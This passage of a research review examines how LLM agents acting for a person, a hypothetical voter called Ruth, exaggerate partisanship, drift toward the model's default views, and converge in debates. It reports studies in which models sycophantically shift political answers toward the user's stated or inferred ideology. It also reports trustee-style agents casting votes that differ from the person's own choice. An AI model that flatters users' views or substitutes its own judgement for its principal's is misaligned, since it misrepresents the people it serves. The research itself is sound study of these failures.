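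The first layer was a list of things the person loved or hated, such as "You hate Donald Trump". It was based on the survey's feeling thermometers, with a rating of 90 or more counted as love and 10 or less as hate. The other layers were the person's party identity ("You are a strong Democrat") and their vote in 2020. The researchers removed these layers one after another. The barest persona had none of them but still described the person as, for example, slightly liberal.

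The personas first answered a questionnaire. They rated both parties on the thermometer, said whether each party's members were honest, selfish and so on, and said whom they would follow online. Then 500 of them used a simulated Twitter for 5,000 steps, in ten separate runs. At each step an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it read the author's short public biography and decided whether to follow them. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers report consistent results for three other models, including GPT-5.4-mini.

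| Measure | Full persona | Without loves and hates | Also without party | Also without past vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards own party minus the other | 15 points too wide | Matches the survey | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Good traits for own party, bad for the other | Almost universal | No change | Weaker | Weaker |
| Stated willingness to follow opponents | Very low | No change | Higher | 46% of Democrats, 22% of Republicans |
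| Links between the parties in the network | Almost none | No change | Republicans near real rates | Democrats near real rates too |

When given the full persona, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. The survey had no comparable question, so nobody knows how real respondents would have answered, but they almost certainly would not have been unanimous.

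The network was just as divided. Michailidis and colleagues measured segregation by subtracting the number of links within parties from the number between them and dividing by the total, so −1 means complete separation. With the full persona, the network scored close to −1. Removing the love and hate lists together with party identity raised the score the most, and reposts also became less concentrated on strong partisans.

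Removing the same statements only from the public biographies, which other agents could see, had little effect. So the separation came mainly from each agent's own instructions, not from agents recognising opponents by their labels. Social interaction may not be necessary for this kind of error. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) reports that when two Llama models and a Qwen model generated people's social networks, they gave Democrats too many Democratic contacts and Republicans too few. Larger models made much the same errors.

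No version of the persona matched every benchmark, because each partisan statement mainly affected the questions it resembled. The love and hate lists came from thermometer ratings, so removing them corrected those ratings but did not change the agents' opinions of their opponents' characters. Those opinions, and the choice of whom to follow, depended on party identity. By the time the Democratic agents followed enough Republicans to match the benchmark, the gap in their thermometer ratings had fallen below the real one.

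The three benchmarks also come from different groups of people, so even a perfect simulation of ordinary voters might not match all of them. The thermometer ratings came from the same respondents as the personas. The figures for following came from Twitter users who followed politicians in 2012, among whom 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. The overall rate of links between the parties, 21.5%, came from a network of state legislators.

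### Salience, and why soccer made no difference

Michailidis and colleagues suggest salience as a possible explanation. Survey respondents are asked for a position on every question, including those they don't care about. Ruth might give a view on guns in the survey and then not think about guns for a month. In a persona, that view becomes a permanent instruction with the same standing as her age and job.

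Other work fits this account. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that longer and richer persona descriptions typically moved larger models further from their default political position. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* found more exaggeration when models saw more of a user's past posts. But moving away from the default isn't necessarily an error, because some people hold views far from it.

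Political statements might dominate because there are so many of them, so the researchers tested whether a non-political one would dilute their effect. They told half the agents "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". This did not change political polarization, whether or not the agents also had the partisan statements. As the researchers removed those statements, agents began to divide over soccer, but never as sharply as they had over politics.

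The result rules out the version of salience in which a persona's statements share a fixed amount of influence, but it is compatible with one in which each statement affects the agent whenever it is relevant. A love of soccer gives an agent no reason to think better of Republicans, so "You are a strong Democrat" has the same effect as before. Adding hobbies to Ruth's persona therefore probably won't make her agent less partisan.

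The researchers' wording may also explain the thermometer result more simply. The persona described somebody who rated the National Rifle Association at 8 out of 100 as hating it, which may have exaggerated that person's view before the model was given the prompt.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Neither explanation accounts for all of the exaggeration. Jeoung's models exaggerated with no persona at all, so the content of a persona cannot be the only cause. Filling in missing details cannot be the only cause either, because removing the love and hate lists left Michailidis's models with more to fill in, yet the thermometer gap, which had been too wide, closed.

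The agents' judgements of character look more like filling in what the persona left out. The persona didn't include any claim that Republicans are selfish, so the Democratic agents must have inferred it. They did so less once the party label was removed, but that result fits both explanations, because removing the label takes away a salient statement as well as the basis for the stereotype.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* gives some support to the salience explanation. The researchers asked simulated voters about the opposing party before and after they read a balanced policy briefing. GPT-5.1's voters became more hostile by 0.50 points on an 11-point scale, while real people who read the same material became slightly less hostile. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1's voters became 0.75 points less hostile, so the political text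 had evidently caused the increase. However, it had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose voters became 1.36 points less hostile after the policy briefing and 0.75 points less hostile after the unrelated articles. The unrelated articles should not have changed either model's results, since they had nothing to do with the opposing party.

Filling in and salience may also reinforce each other, as they seem to in people. *Stereotypes and Politics* (Bordalo, Tabellini and Yang, 2020) compares what Americans believed about the parties before and after the Cold War ended. As attention moved from foreign threats to domestic problems, people exaggerated the parties' differences more on domestic issues and less on defence. Their beliefs changed more than the parties' real positions did. The paper estimates the strength of stereotyping at about 0.3 on issues that were not salient and 0.4 on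 issues that were. If models work similarly, a political statement in a persona could make the model rely more on a stereotype it already had.

Three experiments could separate the explanations better. The first would keep Ruth's persona the same but change the group she is compared with. For example, one version of a question could contrast Republicans with Democrats, and another could contrast them with libertarians. If the model relies on the heuristic, the traits it exaggerates should change with the comparison, as people's estimates did in the experiment with ordinary objects. The salience explanation doesn't predict this change, because the persona is the same.

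Another test would add a true statement that does not fit her party's stereotype, such as Ruth's support for action on climate change. If salience explains the exaggeration, the agent should overdo this and present her as a climate campaigner. If filling in explains it, the agent should get climate right but still follow the party on whatever the persona omits, such as drug prices. When Bang and colleagues tested Qwen, it followed the party on omitted issues. People seem to be more flexible. *Who is the Party* (2025) found that meeting partisans who did not fit the stereotype moderated people's beliefs about the party as a whole.

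The third experiment would ask respondents for their position on each issue and how important the issue is to them, then put only the positions in the persona. If salience is the cause, the simulated answers should be most exaggerated on the issues the real person cares about least, because the persona turns a passing opinion into a standing instruction. Filling in would not produce this pattern, since the persona already states the person's position on every issue.

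## Writing in a partisan's voice

A survey answer gives only a position, but a written reply also has a tone and a vocabulary, and it shows more or less openly whose side the writer is on. Ruth's agent could state her position on a tax rise correctly and still draft a comment that she would be embarrassed to sign. The evidence on political writing comes from models imitating real social media users, and from forum comments that people probably wrote with ChatGPT's help. None of it comes from agents drafting for a principal who then checked the draft.

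### Answering the same tweet

The most direct test is *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, which Jacopo Nudo and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome released in July 2025. They picked 1,186 people, each with at least 50 tweets, from a public collection of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 American presidential election. These people had written about 3,900 replies to other users' political tweets. For each reply, the researchers asked a model to pose as the person who wrote it and answer the same tweet in no more than 100 characters.

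They tested a large and a small model from each of three families: Google's (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), Mistral and DeepSeek. They gave each model two kinds of persona. One contained only a number for the person's political leaning, from −1 for a supporter of Harris or Biden to 1 for a supporter of Trump. The other contained the person's username, biography and 30 of their tweets, but not the number.

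In one case, somebody tweeted that non-voters and anti-Biden protest voters should wake up before the country lost its democracy. The real user replied that the writer had "better wake up and think" before voting for Biden and losing their rights. Gemma, which had seen that user's past tweets, replied, "Exactly! They're letting the radical left destroy everything we hold dear," and called "Sleepy Joe" a menace. Gemma took the user's political side, but it replaced the retort with slogans and opened by agreeing with the tweet the user was arguing against.

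### A score that can be too high

The researchers ran every tweet and reply through an automatic classifier. A text scored *s* = 1 if it explicitly supported Trump or the Republicans, −1 if it explicitly supported Biden, Harris or the Democrats, and 0 if it did neither. They then averaged the scores of 50 of each person's past tweets. People with an average above 0.25 went into the Republican category (*C* = 1), people below −0.25 into the Democratic one (*C* = −1), and everybody else into the neutral one (*C* = 0). Ideological consistency measures how closely a set of replies keeps to the person's category:

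consistency = 1 − average of |*C* − *s*| / 2

Suppose that of every ten political posts Ruth writes on X, four support the Republicans, five support neither party, and one sides with the Democrats on drug prices. Her average is 0.3, so she counts as a Republican. If her replies follow the same pattern, the four Republican ones have a loss of 0, the five neutral ones have a loss of 0.5 each, and the Democratic one has a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.35, so her consistency is 0.65.

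Suppose Ruth's agent writes nine Republican replies and one neutral one. Its consistency is 0.95, while hers is 0.65. The formula rounds her 0.3 up to 1 before comparing the replies with it, so only someone who posts nothing but support for the party gets a perfect score. An accurate agent would score 0.65, as Ruth does, but that score would not prove it accurate. Three Republican replies and seven neutral ones also score 0.65, and they leave out her view on drug prices.

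For neutral users, the warning sign is an agent that scores lower than the person, rather than higher, because a partisan reply in either direction loses 0.5.

### What thirty tweets changed

When the larger DeepSeek model had only the leaning score, about 45% of the replies it wrote for Republican users supported the Republican side. When it had past tweets, 95% did. With past tweets, the share of its replies for neutral users that were neutral also fell from 71% to 13%, which lowered its consistency for those users from about 0.86 to 0.57.

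The next table covers all six models when they had the past tweets. The percentages and rates are calculated from the counts in the paper's supplement. "Democratic" and "Republican" describe how the classifier labeled the reply, not the person behind it.

| Writer | Democratic replies | Neutral replies | Republican replies | Hashtags per 100 Democratic replies | Hashtags per 100 Republican replies |
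|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | 36% | 22% | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 | 62% | 18% | 20% | 32 | 28 |
| Mistral, large | 61% | 13% | 26% | 48 | 42 |
| Mistral, small | 65% | 7% | 27% | 77 | 69 |
| DeepSeek, large | 63% | 8% | 29% | 65 | 54 |
| DeepSeek, small | 60% | 13% | 27% | 66 | 62 |

Nearly half of what real users wrote during an election campaign took no explicit side. When six models wrote as those users, that share fell to between 7% and 18% for five of them. It was 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Nudo and colleagues judged to have reproduced the users' politics best. Taking sides too often is therefore a common error, but a model can largely avoid it.

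Most of the hashtags the models overused were campaign tags. #MAGA, #MAGA2024 and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. Two nastier tags that real users had coined, #oldmantrump and #kamalaistheproblem, appeared slightly less often in DeepSeek's replies than in real ones.

The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, a tool that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. About 5% of the real replies scored above their threshold of 0.6. Models given only a leaning score wrote few toxic replies. They wrote more when given past tweets, and the two Google models exceeded the human rate.

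The researchers also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in the prompt. If an agent drew on the person's whole range, its replies would be spread evenly across the ranks, and one in 31 would be more toxic than all 30 tweets. But most models' replies ranked in the upper half. The ranks for Google's models peaked sharply at the very top, so their replies were often at least as toxic as the person's most toxic tweet.

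Some of that could be fair. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of election posts on X, found that each party's posts drew more toxic replies from the other party than from its own supporters, though the differences were small. If a user's 30 tweets included milder remarks among friends, a faithful reply to an opponent might well rank above the middle, but it would not repeatedly rank at the maximum.

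### More consistent and less lifelike

Nudo and colleagues call this pattern "generative exaggeration". The more information a model had about a person, the more consistently its replies took that person's side, and the less they resembled the person's own in partisanship, stylistic ornament and temper. This is awkward for Ruth, because the obvious way to teach an agent how she writes is to give it her old posts.

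The trade-off applies to only some of the features that make writing lifelike. Giving the models past tweets brought their range of vocabulary closer to that of real users, although they still repeated themselves more over thousands of replies. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply as users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. When the models had only a written description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten of the user's real replies and relevant earlier posts typically lowered its accuracy by around ten percentage points.

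Yet the same additions that brought the replies closer to the person's style moved them further from what the person had said. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Toxicity also remained one of the features that distinguished the models' replies from human ones, and on X and Reddit it became relatively more important once the other differences had shrunk.

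Past posts can still be useful. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to predict a user's next reply, and found that real past replies consistently worked better than a biography that another model had written from them. Their examples still include some of the familiar exaggeration. When a tweet complained that Skittles had gone woke, the real user answered that they had never really liked Skittles and now knew why. Llama 3.1, given both the biography and the past replies, told the author of the tweet, "I bet you are a total loser in life."

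So past posts contain information that a description leaves out, and models misuse some of it. Nudo's team suggest that training leads models to give extra weight to slogans and labels because those words predict the words around them well. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The experiment's design may account for some of the exaggeration. All the past tweets came from a collection about the election, so the model's input showed each user discussing nothing else. The same salience problem affects persona statements taken from surveys. The prompt with the tweets also described the biography as reflecting the user's ideology and instructed the model to use it as a guide to tone. The limit of 100 characters favours slogans, whereas a quarter of the real replies were at least 127 characters long.

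The classifier counted only explicit support, so it could label a sarcastic reply neutral even if any follower would recognise it as Republican. Adding #MAGA to the same reply would make it count as Republican. Some of the rise in consistency may therefore come from more explicit replies, with no change of position. For Ruth, that would still be a fault, but a smaller one than having her views changed.

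Gemini 2.0 Flash and the other models are now well out of date, and the closest studies from 2026 each differ in an essential way. Michailidis's team included GPT-5.4-mini but did not measure how its agents wrote. Schwager's models had only eight billion parameters. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) built agents from the profiles of real Reddit users and let them join discussions of entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships rather than politics. Those agents were more positive and much less toxic than the people in the original threads. Personas made the agents' comments more varied, but they were still more alike than people's. On a measure of how similar the comments in a discussion were, people scored 0.225, agents with personas 0.458 and agents without them 0.541.

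### Do models caricature the right more?

Nudo and colleagues found that models caricatured both left-leaning and right-leaning users. They also report that models consistently tended to caricature right-leaning users more, but they give no single figure for the difference, and their own counts provide little support for it.

Given past tweets, every model wrote 8% to 37% fewer Republican replies than the real users had, and at least twice as many Democratic ones. The models also used more hashtags than real replies from the same side did, with 3 to 22 times as many in Democratic replies and 2 to 17 times as many in Republican ones. The Democratic multiple was higher for all six models, and emojis followed the same pattern. The real replies contained only 27 hashtags on the Democratic side and 49 on the Republican side, so the exact multiples mean little, but their direction counts against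 the claim.

The counts cannot settle the question because they group replies by the side they support, not by the user the agent was imitating. For Republican users, 95% of DeepSeek's replies supported the Republican side, so the extra Democratic replies must have come mainly from agents imitating Democrats and neutral users. An agent might well make Ruth sound further right than she is while making her undecided neighbour sound further left.

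When given only a leaning score, most models wrote replies for Republicans that were less consistently Republican than those of the real users. This error is closer to dilution than to caricature.

Other studies are just as mixed. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that models matched conservatives less well than liberals, and Jeoung's comparison of two versions of Llama 2 suggested that chat training exaggerates Republicans in particular. But in Michailidis and colleagues' mock social network, agents of both parties with full personas preferred their own party to the maximum degree. Republican agents became the more closed group only after the researchers removed the party labels. To support that result, the researchers cite Nudo's asymmetry and observations of real networks, but they also cite a recent experiment in which real Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side equally. *Validating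 LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* found that the direction of the error depended on the model.

A real difference between the parties could also be mistaken for a caricature. *F*** You Biden* found that Republican posts were only negligibly more toxic than Democratic ones, and that whether a reply crossed party lines mattered far more. A model would therefore be accurate if it made Republicans slightly ruder than Democrats, but not if it made them much ruder.

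Firmer evidence of asymmetry comes from a different task. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that all six models tested shifted their answers several times further for a user who claimed to be a conservative Republican than for one on the left. The models that initially leaned furthest left tended to shift the most. If the same happens when models imitate partisans, they may adjust more for the right simply because they start further from it. A larger adjustment is not necessarily an overshoot, however. On present evidence, Ruth has good reason to expect exaggeration, but only weak reason to expect more of it than a Democrat would get.

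### More polarized and more polite

People who use a chatbot to help write their own comments are closer to principals than the users in Nudo's dataset, who had no part in what the models wrote for them. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of such help in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. Using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors, they compared the change after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the change at the same time of year in 2021.

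They scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) according to whether its phrases were more common among Democrats or Republicans in Congress. For instance, "gun violence" counted as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. After the launch, liberal authors' comments moved 0.003 to the left and conservative authors' comments 0.003 to the right. Most comments cluster so tightly around zero that a shift of this size would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Average toxicity, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.002 from 0.173.

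The shift in position occurred mainly among people who seldom commented, whose comments also became longer and more predictable, as ChatGPT's tend to be. Replies that looked machine-assisted moved from their author's usual position towards that of the post they answered. This made replies to political allies more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate. The first effect was stronger, so the forum as a whole became more polarized.

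Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, found a similar shift in simulated Reddit users. When the researchers added favourable arguments to the message a simulated user was answering, the user's predicted stance rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Merely rewording the message hardly changed the stance. The study covered opinions about AI models such as Claude and DeepSeek, and the researchers did not measure how far the real users would have moved.

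The contrast between the politer comments on Reddit and the toxic replies in Nudo's experiment may come from the different material the models were given. Nudo's models wrote few toxic replies until they saw the users' own tweets, some of which were toxic. Most people who asked ChatGPT for help with a comment in the winter of 2022 presumably typed a request without pasting in thirty of their old posts, so they got its usual polite style. Chakraborty's mild agents also fit this explanation, since their models came from discussions of games and gadgets. An easy test would be to give a model the same person's past posts with and without the angry ones.

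Wang's evidence also has weaknesses. The researchers could not see who had used ChatGPT. They relied partly on OpenAI's 2019 detector, and when analyzing replies they counted the 30% of comments that looked least human as assisted, which is surely far too many for the first three months. Comments that looked human also became milder. Wang and colleagues think people adapted to a politer forum, but the detector could equally have missed some assisted comments, or something else could have changed on Reddit that winter.

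If both findings hold, Ruth's persona and the message her agent is answering both influence its reply. They both push the reply further right when the message comes from a fellow Republican, but they conflict when it comes from a Democratic councillor. The result may then be something like Gemma's reply, which began with "Exactly!" and went on to denounce the radical left.

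## The opposite error: drifting towards the model's views or the user's expected ones

Besides party stereotypes, the model's default stance and sycophancy can pull an agent away from Ruth's views. The default stance can dilute her views with opinions she may not hold at all. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to believe or want. It can pull the agent towards whatever the model associates with people like Ruth, which may be the party line again.

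Most of the evidence comes from invented voters, questionnaires and staged debates. One study followed real ChatGPT users, but they were asking about an election rather than having an agent act for them.

### Predicting a vote and judging an interest

Fulay and colleagues compared two ways for a model to vote on someone's behalf. They gave four models biographies of 100 fictional people (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). The models also received ten contested proposals, such as universal health care and higher immigration, and five on matters where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Each proposal also had a reversed version.

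In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how good each outcome would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. If *w* is the weight on the long term, each vote is worth

*U* = (1 − *w*) × short-term score + *w* × long-term score

and the trustee casts the vote with the higher *U*. A second version scored six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

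Maria, one of the invented Republicans, is a fiscal conservative who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal health care. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term, because of the disruption, and 70 in the long term, because of her parents' needs. It scored a no vote at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. With all the weight on the short term, no wins by 75 to 55. Yes wins once *w*, the weight on the long term, passes 0.5, and at 0.8 it wins by 67 to 55.

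The table shows how often votes on the contested proposals matched the model's own default.

| Models and voters | Predicting the vote | Judging long-term interest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
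| Voters earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Averaged over the four models, support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. In the reversed version, the share of voters who rejected a proposal to limit immigration also rose, from 70% to 88%. The reversed version matters because GPT-4o mini sometimes approved of whatever it was asked about. As a trustee, it had 97% of voters in favour of raising tariffs and 100% in favour of keeping them low.

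The shift towards the default does not prove that the models were imposing their politics. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and short of money. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 85 and 90 and a no vote at 50 and 40, so yes wins however much weight the long term is given. Her vote changed because the question changed from what she would choose to what would benefit her, and a pension plainly would. Several of the contested proposals offer health care, housing or money, which may be why poorer voters shifted so much. It is less obvious that self-interest explains the shift on immigration.

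The results for the expert-consensus proposals are similarly ambiguous. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100% when the models acted as trustees, but their defaults already favoured restrictions, so we can't tell whether they followed the evidence or their own stance. Ruth wants action on climate change, so she would lose nothing on that issue, but her agent could well vote against her views on immigration.

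Even when the models were only predicting votes, 78% of their predictions for independents matched the default. The invented independents may have happened to be liberal, or the models may have fallen back on their own stance when a biography had no party affiliation to guide them. Fulay and colleagues cannot tell which, because the biographies do not describe real voters.

### When the brief says almost nothing

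Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested more directly what happens when a persona is thin. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol eight two-option policy questions from Korean national surveys and compared its choices with those of real Koreans. Without a persona, the model missed the real percentages by an average of 41 points. Telling it that it was a Korean citizen reduced the average error only to 39 points and changed its answers by more than two points on just one of the eight questions.

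Adding sex, age, education and region reduced the error to 30 points. Adding a full life story did not reduce it further. On a question about climate technology, 51% of real respondents chose the first position. GPT-6 Sol chose it every time without a persona, but only 12% of the time with full personas. The added detail moved the model from overstating public support for that position to understating it.

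The default varies between developers. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, the Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to 80% of its political questions, while Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. If those habits carried over to an agent, OpenAI's model might dilute Ruth's objection to a tax rise by adding arguments for the rise, and Gemini might do so by summarising both sides without saying that she objects.

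### Do debating agents still converge?

A model's default stance could also take over gradually as agents argue. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) found that simulated partisans drifted towards the model's default, even when a Republican debated another Republican. The researchers then trained the model to lean towards a different viewpoint, and the agents' behaviour changed with it. This is good evidence that the default caused the drift, because if the cause had been better arguments on one side, the training would not have changed it.

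In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had AI agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American argue for ten rounds about abortion, climate change, guns and immigration. They tested five models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini, and had another model score every statement from 1 to 7. The Republican agents generally moved towards the Democrats, while the Democratic and neutral agents stayed roughly where they began.

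There were exceptions. In the basic debate about guns, Llama's Republican first softened and then hardened its opposition to stricter laws. When two Republicans debated immigration with a neutral agent, their views became more intense. All the models, including the one that did the scoring, were small even for 2025.

For newer models, convergence depends on which model runs the agents. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested groups of ten agents, five firmly for subsidising electric vehicles and five firmly against. In each of 20 rounds, the agents made statements, read one another's and filled in a six-question survey. In a control condition, they filled in the survey repeatedly without discussion. The table gives the average distance an agent moved on a scale from −1 to 1.

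| Model | Agents still on their original side after discussion | Movement with discussion | Movement without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side, whichever model it ran on. So discussion caused Claude Opus 5's agents to abandon their positions, although GPT-4.1's agents kept theirs under the same procedure.

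Agents with milder personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars, were less stable even when left alone. Over 20 rounds of repeated surveys, the spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5's agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14, while among GPT-4.1's it rose to 0.60. Ruth's view on guns is similarly mild. If these results carry over, one model would gradually lose her objection and another would exaggerate it, even with nobody arguing against her.

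Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did not measure the models' default stances, so their agents may just have been averaging one another's opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports signs of another influence. Averaging alone cannot move agents outside the range of opinions the group started with, but agents from some model families left that range, as if drawn to a point outside it.

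Agents can also switch sides without hearing from other agents. Jang and colleagues put agents in groups of six, three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents switched sides, depending on the model. The researchers then had the same agents speak for three rounds without seeing what the others said. For five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as after the debates. Someone reading the debates could easily have attributed the changes to persuasion.

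Those agents' starting positions were their earlier survey answers, which the debate instructions did not mention. In every model, far fewer agents changed sides when the instructions restated their position in one line. This may explain why the committed agents in the electric-vehicle study never switched when left alone, since their personas contained the position throughout. Having the position in their personas did not stop Claude Opus 5's agents from switching once the others started talking.

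*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports less false consensus when each perspective in a policy debate runs on a different model. If Ruth's agent and her Democratic neighbour's agent run on the same model, some of the agreement they reach may come from the model rather than the two women.

### Answers that follow the asker

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main experiment changed only how the asker introduced themselves. One introduction read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another said "progressive Democrat", and the control had no introduction.

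They used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions that most divided the parties, and checked whether each model's answer to each one was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the introduction came from the conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when it came from the progressive Democrat. An introduction from an academic researcher changed the share by no more than five points in any model, so the larger shifts came from the politics of the introduction.

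The rightward shift was eight times the leftward one when measured by the distance between the models' answers and real partisans' answers. The difference looks smaller when measured by the share of questions, at 28 to 62 percentage points for the rightward shift and 10 to 17 for the leftward one. In either case, the models had less room to move left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models were adapting to an imagined user even when no one had been introduced. For the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The models' apparent default stance may therefore be partly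 sycophancy towards an imagined academic. However, models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, and a model that leans left might name the left-leaning answer whatever the question.

Another possibility is that the models treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but argue that it cannot explain all of it, partly because the most left-leaning models moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). That is weak support, because the same pattern would appear if all six models ended at the same conservative position for any reason.

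A shift to the right is not bad in itself for Ruth, because her agent should sound more like her than like the model's default. But the introduction contained only a label, so the models could move only towards a generic conservative Republican. That would make her agent represent her views better on taxes but worse on climate.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated ideology influences models' answers far more than other facts about the user. They gave eight models descriptions of users and asked questions from election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers given to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

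They also found that changing a question's wording, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", reversed which side a model took in 16.9% of comparisons for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. An agent answering a consultation might therefore respond to the politics of whoever drafted it. Loaded wording and assumptions from the liberal side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, compared with 0.23 for those from the conservative side. So the larger rightward shift in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment does not hold for every kind of political cue.

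Some models hardly adapt, or adapt in the wrong direction. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Standing instructions to take a left or right position had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1. Adding sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers to the user's message had more effect, which grew as the number of samples rose from one to nine.

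The researchers then reversed the test questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer. Most models shifted the opposite way from what their samples implied, which suggests that they had not been following the samples' politics. The exceptions were Google's small Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano. The two GPT-5 models also adapted as expected in six languages.

### What memory did in real accounts

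None of these experiments involved real users, but the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton study that did. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races took part using their own ChatGPT accounts. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. The participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

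Two models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to 3 (favouring Republicans) and weren't told which ones had used memory. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side. The researchers asked everything twice in each setting to account for ChatGPT's ordinary variation between answers.

The average shift is small, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and the analysis is preliminary. Individual answers sometimes changed much more. When a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the cost of prescription drugs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer without memory and a recommendation to vote Democratic with it. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about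 how to vote made such a recommendation, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

The Ohio voter's priorities resemble Ruth's, and the example shows why a shift towards the user is hard to judge. The answer became more balanced between the parties but may have responded less to the one issue the voter had named.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports much stronger effects in simulated conversations. Models posing as users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines without stating an ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and most strongly when the user was extreme. These simulated users kept expressing their views on the topic, whereas the Princeton participants asked the researchers' questions and ChatGPT had only their past conversations to go on. An agent that has worked for Ruth for a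 year would have more information than that, but her political views might be a small part of it.

### Which pull should be stronger

No study has varied the persona's detail, the strength of the identity cue and the request for judgement together, so any account of when each pull dominates is inferred from separate experiments.

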